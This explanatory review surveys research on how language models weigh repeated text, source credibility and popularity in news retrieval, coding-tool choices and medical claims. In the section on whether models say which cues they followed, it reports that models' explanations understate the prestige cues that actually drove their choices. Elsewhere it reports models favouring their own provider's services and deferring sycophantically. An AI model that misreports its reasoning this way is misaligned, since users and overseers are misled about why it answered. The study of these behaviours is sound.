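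Copying is common, at least in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and matched 18.9% of them to an article at another outlet. The true share is higher, because many of the matching articles were outside their sample. Of 150 matched pairs that they sorted with help from an AI assistant, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. Their matching software caught 92% of copies that the researchers had trimmed the way newspapers trim agency stories, but none of the 600 that language models had reworded.

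*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) includes 48 test questions about facts that appear on more than one page of a long document. For about half of these questions, the five top-ranked pages used as input included both the page marked as the source and a copy of the fact.

When the retrieved pages all agree, extra copies have little effect on whether a model answers correctly. Ross and colleagues asked models of 1 to 12 billion parameters about invented events and gave them up to five documents, all supporting the right answer. Exact copies and paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers, while documents of different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, improved correctness by 17% to 47%. In a small test of 60 questions in *CUE-R* (2026), duplicating a passage changed whether the answer was correct in at most 6.7% of cases, although it altered which passages the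 model drew on.

### Repeated text against a more credible source

Copies have more influence when sources disagree. Ross and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models faced with conflicting web pages mostly followed the page most relevant to the query and largely ignored signs of credibility. Other studies from that year found that models tend to side with the majority. But a majority of sources usually also contains more text, and those studies did not separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of the amount of text.

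*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how the source of a claim affects which of two conflicting facts a model chooses. The researchers took tables of facts about invented people, buildings and products, and made a second version of each with one detail changed, such as a date of birth. They showed a model both versions, asked it to choose the correct detail, and measured how the probability of each choice changed when they attributed the tables to made-up sources. Most of the 13 open models, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

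The researchers then gave the social media version extra support against a single government table. Every model switched to the social media version when two accounts each supplied a copy of the same table (an average shift of 33.9 percentage points) and when one account supplied its table twice (30.0 points). When both accounts' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models kept to the government's version.

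The repeated text therefore caused most of the effect. Naming a second account added about 4 points when the table already appeared twice, and about 6 when it appeared once. According to the theory of independent witnesses, the number of accounts should matter and repetition should add nothing. Two accounts named above one table should count as much as two accounts with a table each, and an account that repeats itself should count as one. An instruction to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original preference.

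Each model in this test had to pick one of two answers immediately, without written reasoning, so a slight leaning could decide the outcome. Metales and colleagues instead asked models whether a single claim about an invented person was true or false. They supplied one or several reports of the claim, attributed to invented outlets. The table shows how often four models accepted a false claim, with each figure based on 80 claims.

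| Reports supplied | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | phi4 (14 billion) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| 3 copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| 10 copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| 3 copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| 3 different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

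Three copies greatly increased acceptance in the two small models. Ten copies had less effect than three, perhaps because the models handled the longer input less well. Some of phi4's answers to long inputs ran past the length limit, and the researchers counted those as rejections.

Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet, so it seems to have responded to the number of outlet names. Yet Schuster and colleagues swayed a Llama 3.2 of the same size, among other models, by repeating a table from one account. The task may explain the difference, since a model probably needs more support to accept a claim on its own than to choose it over a competing claim.

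Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no statistically significant difference between one report and three copies, but it accepted every lie reported in three different wordings. This is partly reasonable, because reporters who work separately use different words. But a newspaper that rewrites a press release also changes the wording, and the model could not tell which had happened.

The reports had much less effect on claims that contradicted what a model had learned in training. phi4 accepted 7% of such false claims with no report and 24% with three copies of a report. The rates for genuine updates to known facts were similar, at 5% and 20%. A model that learned the 90-day password rule in training might therefore reject the newer advice about as often as it would reject a false claim.

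### Paraphrases and distinct documents

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) uses 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine passages from real web pages for each. Four models first answered without any passages. They then received up to ten arguing for the opposite answer, either distinct passages or paraphrases of a single passage. In a sample of 200 questions, paraphrases changed 70% to 77% of answers, depending on the model, and distinct passages changed 63% to 68%.

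The result is surprising, because distinct passages contain more information, but some details qualify it. In Llama-3.1-70B, one or two distinct passages were more persuasive than the same number of paraphrases, and paraphrases became more persuasive only when there were more of them. Most passages in the collection were also weak, with no citations, data or expert testimony, so adding distinct ones often meant adding poor arguments. The passages also lacked source names and dates, which the models would have as cues on the web.

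The models changed their answers less often, and needed more evidence to do so, when the input already contained one passage for each side. A single dissenting page can therefore limit the effect of repetition, if the search retrieves it. With both sides present, distinct passages had more effect than paraphrases on Llama-3.1-70B, although paraphrases sometimes still had more effect on smaller models. Llama-3.1-70B was also 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the passage supporting that answer came first.

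*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favorable to the models, reporting that most of them discounted exact repetitions much more strongly than their response to a single message predicted. Three identical copies likewise hardly swayed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many models may have some ability to recognize word-for-word copies, which would leave rewritten copies as the harder problem.

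### What happens when a model is told about its sources

The last row of the table tests whether a model can use information about where reports come from. Three reprints of one story should count as one report, so acceptance should return to the level in the first row. The note saying that the reports were reprints made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and accepted none of the false claims, compared with 64% after a single report. It also accepted almost none of the true claims about invented people, because in every condition the models treated those nearly the same as the false ones.

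So Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored the report when it should have counted it once. This was partly because it had to answer "true" or "false". When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the lies after a single report and answered "unsure" to all of them after the note, which is a much smaller gap. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which compares models' answers with exact probability calculations, also observes that an instruction about copies can weaken evidence that isn't a copy.

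In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied the description of a source's reliability. They studied factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user seems to believe a wrong one, and wanted to know whether the user has any special influence. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. They then added one sentence supporting a wrong option and changed only its source, which could be the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources in agreement. In another test, they stated that the source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

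Credible outside sources led the models to the wrong answer far more often than the user did, and the user did so more often than the friend. The models followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often chose the source's. The results differed little whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply, which suggests that the models were not simply trying to please the user.

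Models differed a great deal. In a comparison that also included corrections of wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of suggestions presented as the user's unsupported opinion and 98% of those attributed to a credible source (a textbook or an expert). Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but its adoption rate was only 6 percentage points higher for credible sources than for unsupported opinions.

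The experiment does not show whether agreement among sources influences a model more than stated accuracy does, because no prompt set one against the other. The sentences about agreement also contained other cues, such as "two independent subject experts". In a cleaner test, two sources with a stated accuracy of 50% each would support one option, and one source with a stated accuracy of 90% would support another.

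Suppose each question has ten options and a source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. A source that is right half the time then multiplies the odds of its answer over any other option by 0.5/(0.5/9), or 9. A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 0.9/(0.1/9), or 81. Two independent 50% sources that agree therefore deserve exactly as much weight as one 90% source, and a model that consistently favored either the pair or the single source would be giving too much weight to either agreement or accuracy. If the two weaker sources tended to make the same mistakes, they would deserve less weight.

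Shapira and colleagues also tested two smaller open models after setting to zero 1,000 parameters in each whose removal should reduce deference to the user. Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to the user on 37.5% of questions instead of 57.4%. It also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources corrected a mistake.

Before the change, Llama-3.1-8B barely distinguished between the user and a source described as reliable, which may explain the result. When the user suggested the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 5.91. When a source described as reliable suggested it, they rose by 6.14. An adjustment that made the model more sceptical of one was therefore likely to make it more sceptical of the other. Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect in the four frontier models.

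### Do models keep track of how much evidence there is?

A reliable page, such as a clinical guideline, may summarize forty trials in one sentence, while a forum thread describes each person's experience at length. To compare them, a model has to account for how much evidence is behind each one, as well as which conclusion that evidence supports.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with coins. Suppose that nothing is known about a coin, so that every possible chance of heads is equally likely at the start. After k heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is

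(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With a uniform prior, seeing one head in two tosses gives a 50% estimate that the next toss will be heads, and so does seeing twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the first estimate to 60%, but the second only to about 51%. You can tell how much evidence is behind an estimate by how much it changes with new evidence, but not from the estimate alone.

The researchers gave models either a full record of 64 tosses or a one-sentence summary of the number of heads and tails. They followed it with 16 new tosses. By repeating this with different shares of heads, they could fit the equation

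new estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence, κ is the share in the new tosses, and c is a constant. The old evidence is then worth 16 × a/S new tosses. For an ideal observer, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the answer is 64, whether the model saw the record or the summary.

The nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, often gave weights far from the correct value of 64 tosses. They treated the record as worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary as worth between 9 and 151. Larger models came no closer to the correct value. Raising the number of tosses stated in the summary from 8 to 64 should have multiplied its weight by eight, but in the three smallest models it multiplied the weight by between 0.7 and 3.5. The weight also changed when the researchers asked for the estimate in a different way.

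Letting the models reason in writing before answering largely fixed the problem. Three of them wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of between 58 and 67, whether the tosses appeared as a summary or as a record. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

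These results imply that the layout of evidence can affect how a model weighs it. They don't imply that a short guideline will always get less weight than a long thread, since the models sometimes gave the summary too much weight and sometimes too little. Stating how many studies support each claim might help, but web evidence is harder to count than coin tosses. The tosses were independent by design, so the models only had to add them up. With web pages, a model would first have to work out which ones are independent.

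### Authority and volume are different cues

A much-cited scientific paper has both authority and volume, because a citation is a mention by another paper and many people also take it as a mark of quality. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) examined several such signals in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. They gave eight models a research question and ten computer science papers, and asked for the one that best addressed it. Titles and abstracts never changed. The researchers varied the authors, their institutions, the journal or conference, the citation count and the authors' h-indexes. (An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.)

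Swapping these details between high-prestige and low-prestige papers changed 39.2% of recommendations. The figure was between 22% and 27% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and between 33% and 63% for five small open models. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, because the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt.

The distribution of recommendations is stronger evidence. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of recommendations when shown with their own details, but only 32.5% after the swap. The least prestigious made up 20% of the candidates, and their share of recommendations rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. After the swap, both groups received roughly what random choice would give them, as would happen if the effects of better abstracts and better credentials roughly cancelled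 out.

Inflating the credentials of middling papers had much less effect. The models recommended an inflated paper 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose these papers slightly less often than chance.

To find out which signals mattered most, the researchers ran a pilot with three small models and gave each signal a relative weight.

| Signal | Relative weight |
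|---|---|
| Journal or conference | 0.35 |
| Median h-index of the authors | 0.29 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.19 |
| Citation count | 0.14 |
| Institution | 0.03 |

The journal or conference is the clearest authority signal, since editors and reviewers decide what to accept. The citation count is the closest to discussion volume, and it had less than half as much weight. The h-indexes are harder to classify because they measure an author's standing by counting citations. Volume therefore accounts for 14% of the total weight if only the citation count counts as volume, and about 62% if the h-indexes do too.

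A citation count reflects discussion that took place elsewhere. It adds only a number to the model's input, while the repeated tables and reports added text. Schuster and colleagues tested similar numbers and found that all 13 models tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A model can therefore favor a popular source because of a number beside its name, even if that source contributes no more text than its rival.

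### Do models say which cues they followed?

Jinadu and colleagues also searched the models' explanations for mentions of prestige. Under a neutral instruction, 31.6% of explanations mentioned it, and the swap changed 44.2% of recommendations. A strong instruction to ignore prestige and judge only the abstract reduced mentions by about three quarters, to 7.6%, but reduced changed recommendations by less than a third, to 31.4%. Someone who read only the explanations would have thought the instruction worked much better than it did.

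Chance variation could account for part of this gap. If a fifth of recommendations would have changed on a rerun of the same prompt, for example, the changes due to prestige would have fallen by about half, from roughly 24 points to 11. The instruction would still have reduced mentions of prestige more than it reduced the effect of prestige on recommendations.

A milder instruction reduced mentions to 13.4% but hardly affected the choices, 41.9% of which still changed. In the three frontier models combined, it raised the share that changed by 3.9 points, although the increase was not statistically significant for any single model.

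Naphade tested a model's account of its own answer more directly. He asked Llama-3.1-70B which supplied passage would change its answer most if removed, then removed each passage in turn. The model named the right passage on 26% of 200 questions. With about nine passages per question, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so the model's account was better than chance but usually wrong.

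Asking a model about credibility in general can also be misleading. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. The answers and choices usually agreed, but in 38 of 195 comparisons the models significantly favored one source when asked and the other when choosing.

Whether written reasoning is more revealing probably depends on when the model writes it. Naphade asked for step-by-step reasoning after the model had answered, and the probability of "yes" moved by less than half a percentage point on average. The model may just be justifying its answer at that stage. The models that Li and colleagues allowed to reason wrote their counts first, and their answers followed those counts even when the counts were wrong, so the written steps did shape the result. This may not carry over to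 repeated paragraphs, because a model needs to write something down to add up 64 tosses but can follow a repeated paragraph without writing anything.

A direct test would plant a misleading cue, confirm that it changed the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentioned it. Shapira and colleagues planted such cues in their prompts but allowed only an option letter in reply. Their results show how far a textbook or a group of agreeing experts can move a model's answer, but not whether a fuller reply would have explained the change to the user.

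## Do coding assistants recommend popular tools over suitable ones?

A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a web server often lets the assistant choose the programming language and libraries (packages of ready-made code). People can check these choices more easily than most advice. They can compare the program with a reference solution, time it, and check whether its libraries are still maintained or appear in public lists of security flaws. These checks don't always show which tool is most suitable, because a team may sensibly accept a slower program in a language all its members can read.

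### Library and language choices in older models

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote three programs for each of 525 Python tasks. The task descriptions didn't name the libraries in the reference solution, and the prompt told the models to use an external library (one that doesn't come with Python). Stricter and looser versions of that instruction gave similar results.

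All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. That suggests overuse, but a reference solution shows only one way to do a task, and an unnecessary NumPy import does little harm in most programs.

Across 525 tasks, each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries. Twist and colleagues call this a lack of diversity, since more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. The reference solutions to the same tasks are a fairer comparison, and they used 34 libraries.

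The researchers also asked the models to write initial code for five projects, such as a web server and a web scraper, and collected 100 responses per model for each project. Flask, a web framework from 2010, appeared in 88% of the web server responses. FastAPI, from 2018, appeared in 9%, although it was gaining stars faster on GitHub, the main public code-sharing site, where users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. For distributed computing, the models used Dask in 52% of responses, Ray in 16% and Celery in 0.4%.

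A second experiment let the models choose the programming language. On ordinary benchmark tasks, they used Python for 90% to 97% of problems. The researchers then described five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly, and again collected 100 responses from each model. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

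In a third experiment, the models listed the best libraries or languages for the same projects in order. The researchers compared these lists with what the models had actually used, by means of a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. Without ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of tools that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The version in the study also adjusts for ties.

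For libraries, the correlation was statistically significant in only 9 of 40 combinations, where it ranged from 0.41 to 0.73. It was never significant for languages. In just 7 of 40 combinations, the language at the top of the model's list was also the one it used most.

The weak correlation between the libraries that models recommended and those they used is partly due to the method. In the database project, every model used the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of responses, so nearly all other libraries were tied at or near zero. The correlation would have been weak even if SQLAlchemy had also topped the written lists. The mismatch between recommended and used languages doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a model's written advice was a poor guide to its code.

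Models may respond differently to the two requests because they draw on different text for each. Articles that compare languages tend to recommend C++ or Rust for fast programs, while a lot of published example code is in Python. A model could learn both patterns and use whichever the request resembles. Twist and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, the amount of code written with a tool can influence a model's choice more than the amount of discussion recommending it.

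### Is the popular choice a mistake?

A preference for NumPy or Python doesn't by itself show popularity bias. Twist and colleagues had no count of the text about each tool in the models' training data. They also note that Python has not historically been the most used language on GitHub, and suspect that model developers favoured it when selecting training text or during later training.

Star growth is also a weak measure of merit, as the researchers acknowledge. *ADK Arena* (2026), which compares 51 frameworks for building AI agents, treats stars as a sign of community interest and downloads as a sign of use, and reports that the two diverge for several frameworks. Stars probably track discussion volume more closely than quality. Judged by stars, the models didn't simply follow popularity, because Ray and Celery both had more than Dask.

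A familiar tool may also be the better choice because the model makes fewer mistakes with it. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had five models attempt 3,011 exercises in nine languages from LeetCode, a site that checks solutions automatically. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% in Python, 71.2% in Rust, 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. In the two least popular languages, most failures were programs that didn't compile.

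Gu and colleagues found a similar gap when coding tools built 17 applications with six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter helped only by passing error messages back to the tool. Established combinations, such as React with Express, usually worked within one to three attempts, while many applications built with less common ones took more than five or never worked. A user who can't repair the code has good reason to prefer the established framework, even if an expert would get a faster program from another.

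Both studies included GPT-4o-mini, so comparing its results gives a rough test of this defence. It wrote all 100 versions of the trading platform in Python. On LeetCode, however, it solved 42.0% of exercises in Python, 41.7% in C++ and 45.5% in Java, so it did about as well in two languages that are usually faster. The defence is stronger for its avoidance of Rust, in which it solved only 24.1%. Short exercises are very different from a trading platform, but the model seems to prefer Python more strongly than its skill in the language justifies.

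### What newer coding agents choose

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands as well as writing code. Using three models and four newly started projects, they gave it 2,430 open-ended requests such as "i need a database, what should i use". They could identify a main choice in 2,073 responses.

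The agent's choices were highly concentrated in some categories. GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests and releases code, received 94% of choices in its category, and the payment company Stripe received 91% in its category. But the agent often passed over long-established tools. It never made Redux its main choice for managing the data behind a web page, but chose the newer Zustand in 57 of 88 responses. It chose the testing tool Vitest 101 times and the older Jest 7 times.

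People have almost certainly written more about Redux and Jest than about their newer rivals, so the total volume of text can't explain these choices. The models may have learned these preferences from recent comparisons or from later training, and Vitest also suits some of the test projects particularly well. Ong and Vikati say they can't separate the effect of a tool's quality from the effect of how often it appears in the training text.

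In 252 responses, about 12%, the agent wrote its own solution instead of choosing a product. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a later test with 810 choices, the newer Fable model chose a vendor's product less often than any earlier model. This weakens the advantage of popular products, although a program the agent has just written has no other users to find its faults.

Amplifying (2026) also reports that models make different choices when asked the same questions in English and Chinese. That would be expected if models follow the text in each language. It could also be good advice, because users of the two languages may have access to different services.

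Studies of real projects have found much more variety in the libraries used than the tests by Twist and colleagues did. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that coding agents had proposed to public projects in four languages or language families. The agents imported 3,988 distinct external libraries. Much of this variety may come from the projects themselves, because an agent editing a program will usually keep to the libraries already in it. Only 1.3% of the proposals added a new library.

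That last figure is uncertain. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 24,000 additions by agents in the same collection of proposals, while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but that alone seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference.

### Cloud providers and popularity

Choices of cloud provider allow a more direct comparison with usage. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) cites a report that gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. When seven models wrote code for cloud hosting, more than 30% of the programs used Amazon, roughly in line with its market share, but only 2% used Azure, far below its share. Market share is an imperfect stand-in for discussion volume, though, since a large company can spend heavily on a service without publishing any code that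 uses it.

A model may also favour its own developer's services. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested ten models linked to companies that sell such services and three with no known link. They used 20 kinds of task that several providers' services could handle, such as translation or file storage, and measured

bias = share of the model's choices going to its own provider − share of the unlinked models' choices going to that provider

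If Gemini chose Google's services 50% of the time and the unlinked models chose them 30% of the time, Gemini's bias would be 20 percentage points. The unlinked models also learn from web text, so subtracting their rate should remove much of the effect of a provider's general popularity.

When they wrote code directly, six of the ten linked models had a statistically significant bias towards their own provider. The largest was 18.8 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models worked as agents, all seven linked models tested had a positive bias, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 39.2 points.

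Part of the increase may come from an agent's own earlier work. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for a project's first file, Google also appeared in 90.3% of the later files the researchers examined, although those files did unrelated jobs. In another test, of three models, the researchers supplied the first file themselves, and the later files mostly used the same provider. An early choice can therefore influence later ones just by being in the model's input.

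The bias may still come from text volume. *The Invisible Hand* suggests that Google may have included many examples of its own services in Gemini's training data. If so, Google would have helped decide the amount of text behind the bias.

### Outdated code and vulnerable versions

When a library replaces a function, years of online tutorials and programs may still use the old one, so a model that favors the most common usage will tend to reproduce it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier measurements across eight Python libraries in which 25% to 38% of models' calls were to functions the libraries' maintainers had marked as outdated.

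*LibEvoBench* (2026) separates this problem from the general difficulty of newer software by comparing functions that changed across several versions of a library with functions that stayed the same. For most models, accuracy on the changed functions fell in newer versions, while accuracy on the stable ones barely changed. Most models also largely ignored the version specified in the prompt. The models had no tools, so the results reflect what they remembered from training.

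In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to solve 1,000 programming problems and state each library's version next to the line that imports it. The models kept choosing the same few versions. For the `requests` library, 75% of the stated versions were 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist.

Depending on the model, the typical version it named had come out 9 to 31 months before its training data ended. For GPT-5.4, the gap was about 16 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that versions released years earlier have had more time to accumulate documentation and code. This is plausible, but the lag may be smaller than it looks. If a library's last release came two years before the training data ended, a model that names the latest version still shows a two-year lag. The researchers also had to ask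 six of the models when their own training data ended.

Old versions often have known security flaws. In this test, between 37% and 56% of each model's programs included at least one library version with a publicly recorded flaw. These figures overstate the effect of the models' own choices, because the researchers only used problems involving libraries with at least one recorded flaw and assumed the newest release when a model gave no version. The most common vulnerable version, Django 6.0.1, appeared in all ten models' results but came out after most of their training data ended, so nearly all of those cases must come from that assumption about missing versions.

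The rate was much lower in real projects, where Singla and colleagues compared agents with people. Of the library versions that agents added or updated to, 2.46% had a flaw that was already public at the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version existed in 87% of the agents' cases. Moving to it required a major upgrade, which can break a program, in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the people's. This would fit a tendency for agents to choose older versions, but the agents and people may have been doing different kinds of tasks.

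### Can tests and current documentation correct the choice?

A common reply to these findings is that modern agents don't have to rely on memory. They can run a program, read the error message and look up the current documentation. Running the program should catch many outdated functions and incompatible versions, because they cause visible failures.

Tests are less useful when an unsuitable tool still works. A trading platform written in Python can pass every test of its calculations and still be too slow to use, which a speed test would show. Version 41.0.3 of the cryptography library installs without an error but has seven known flaws. The agents in the study by Catal and colleagues could also use tools, but most favoured their own provider more than the same models did when writing code directly.

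Wang and colleagues tested whether better information helps by either telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws or giving them a list of versions chosen for safety. The table shows the share of programs with at least one vulnerable version, for four of the ten models.

| Model | Original prompt | Told to avoid known flaws | Given a list of safer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
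| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |

The warning made almost no difference, even though most of the flaws were public before the models' training data ended. A model may have learned that a flaw exists without reliably connecting it to a version number. The list worked much better and also made programs more likely to run. On a separate set of tasks with tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 18.2% to 52.2% with the list. GPT-5.4 already had few compatibility problems, and its rate fell slightly, from 48.6% to 46.7%.

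Correct documentation doesn't guarantee a correct answer, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind*, because a model may still follow what it learned in training. An agent also has to decide to look something up. If it already has a confident default, it may never search for an alternative, and the documentation it does read will be about the tool it has chosen. (Attackers can exploit a different weakness by registering malicious packages under names that models invent.)

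### Could these choices make popular tools more popular?

Gu and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Models write better code with popular tools, so more developers use those tools and publish code that includes them, and later models learn from that code. The first step has the most support, from the tests described above, but the others need evidence about what developers do.

Coding agents are common enough to affect which tools projects use. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) conservatively estimates that more than two thirds of new projects show signs of coding agent use, compared with a little over a quarter of older projects. New projects matter most because their developers are still choosing tools.

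A few tools already dominate some kinds of software. *ADK Arena* reports that five of its 51 agent frameworks account for more than 93% of downloads. Coding assistants may not have caused this, since developers also copy one another and prefer tools that their colleagues know.

Some evidence points the other way. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) follows developers on GitHub who started using Claude Code. Before adopting it, they used an average of 0.9 programming languages a month. In the first month with it, they used about 2.5 more than expected. The increase had shrunk to 0.7 two months later and moved towards zero in the second half of the year. An assistant can evidently help people try unfamiliar languages, though the effect may not last. The study counts languages per developer, so it doesn't show whether developers as a group are moving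 towards the same few.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that developers who work through an AI have less direct contact with a library's maintainers. Many maintainers depend on that contact for some of their rewards, so even a library that agents often choose could lose support.

Public discussion is also shrinking. Wang and colleagues report that the programming site Stack Overflow received more than 180,000 questions a month in 2020 and at most about 18,000 in any month of 2025, and they attribute the fall partly to coding assistants. Libraries that were popular before the fall have a large archive of questions and answers. New libraries will probably build one much more slowly, so models may have to learn about them mainly from documentation and published code.

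## Does medical advice follow clinical evidence or the balance of online talk?

Patients usually can't test medical advice the way a programmer can test code by running it, because most colds clear up whatever people take for them, and a harmful habit may do its damage decades later. Medicine therefore relies on clinical trials, in which researchers compare people who receive a treatment with similar people who don't. Panels of specialists turn the results of many trials into guidelines for doctors. Guidelines are sometimes wrong, and they change, but panels don't base them on how many people have posted about a treatment.

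Thousands of people post about drugs online, as do supplement shops and bloggers who distrust vaccines, so the web holds plenty of text that contradicts clinical trials. Medicine is therefore a good place to find questions on which online talk and the evidence disagree. AI models' answers to medical questions also affect many people, since about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026, according to DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*.

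### Counting the text behind twelve disputed claims

Most developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't count how much of it supports a claim. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, avoided this problem by studying three public collections (Dolma, C4 and RedPajama) and models trained on them. They chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims and represented each by a pair of keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism".

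For each pair, they counted the documents that contained both keywords. Many web pages mention two such words in unrelated places, so they then looked for documents in which the words appeared within 200 characters of each other. They gave up to 100 of these to GPT-4o, which labelled each one as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. The support ratio is

R = s / (s + a)

where s is the number of supporting documents and a is the number of opposing ones. It measures the balance of stance. The estimated number of supporting documents in the whole collection is

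s / (s + a + u) × c × N

where u is the number of unclear documents, N is the number containing both keywords, and c is the fraction of the examined documents in which the keywords were close together. Suppose 10,000 documents contain both keywords, and the words are close together in 40% of those examined. If GPT-4o labels 30 documents as supporting, 30 as opposing and 40 as unclear, the support ratio is 50% and the estimate is 0.3 × 0.4 × 10,000, or 1,200 supporting documents.

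The table gives the results for Dolma, the largest collection. The last column is calculated from the other two and is only a rough figure, especially where the ratio is low.

| Keywords | Supporting documents | Support ratio | Opposing documents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 330 | 66% | 170 |
| Fluoride, cancer | 5,000 | 61% | 3,200 |
| Gerson therapy (a diet), cancer | 7,200 | 52% | 6,600 |
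| Antiperspirant, breast cancer | 1,800 | 43% | 2,400 |
| Vaccines, autism | 46,000 | 31% | 100,000 |
| Ivermectin, COVID | 27,000 | 30% | 63,000 |
| Masks, oxygenation | 390 | 29% | 950 |
| Chelation, autism | 990 | 23% | 3,300 |
| Chelation, cancer | 780 | 20% | 3,100 |
| 5G, COVID | 7,000 | 13% | 47,000 |
| MMS (a bleach), autism | 120 | 6% | 1,900 |
| Vaccines, microchips | 330 | 4% | 7,900 |

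About nine times as many documents support a link between vaccines and autism as support a link between fluoridated water and cancer. But far more documents also oppose the vaccine claim, so its support ratio is 31%, compared with 61% for the fluoride claim. Models should endorse the vaccine claim more readily if they follow the number of supporting documents, and the fluoride claim more readily if they follow the support ratio.

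Jia and colleagues tested the claims on OLMo (trained on Dolma), Flan-T5 (on C4) and Alpaca (on RedPajama). None of the three models denied that fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer or that magnets are effective for arthritis. These two claims had the highest support ratios in Dolma and C4, although in RedPajama the ratio for Gerson therapy was slightly higher than both. Very few documents supported the magnet claim, about 330 in Dolma, 83 in RedPajama and 45 in C4.

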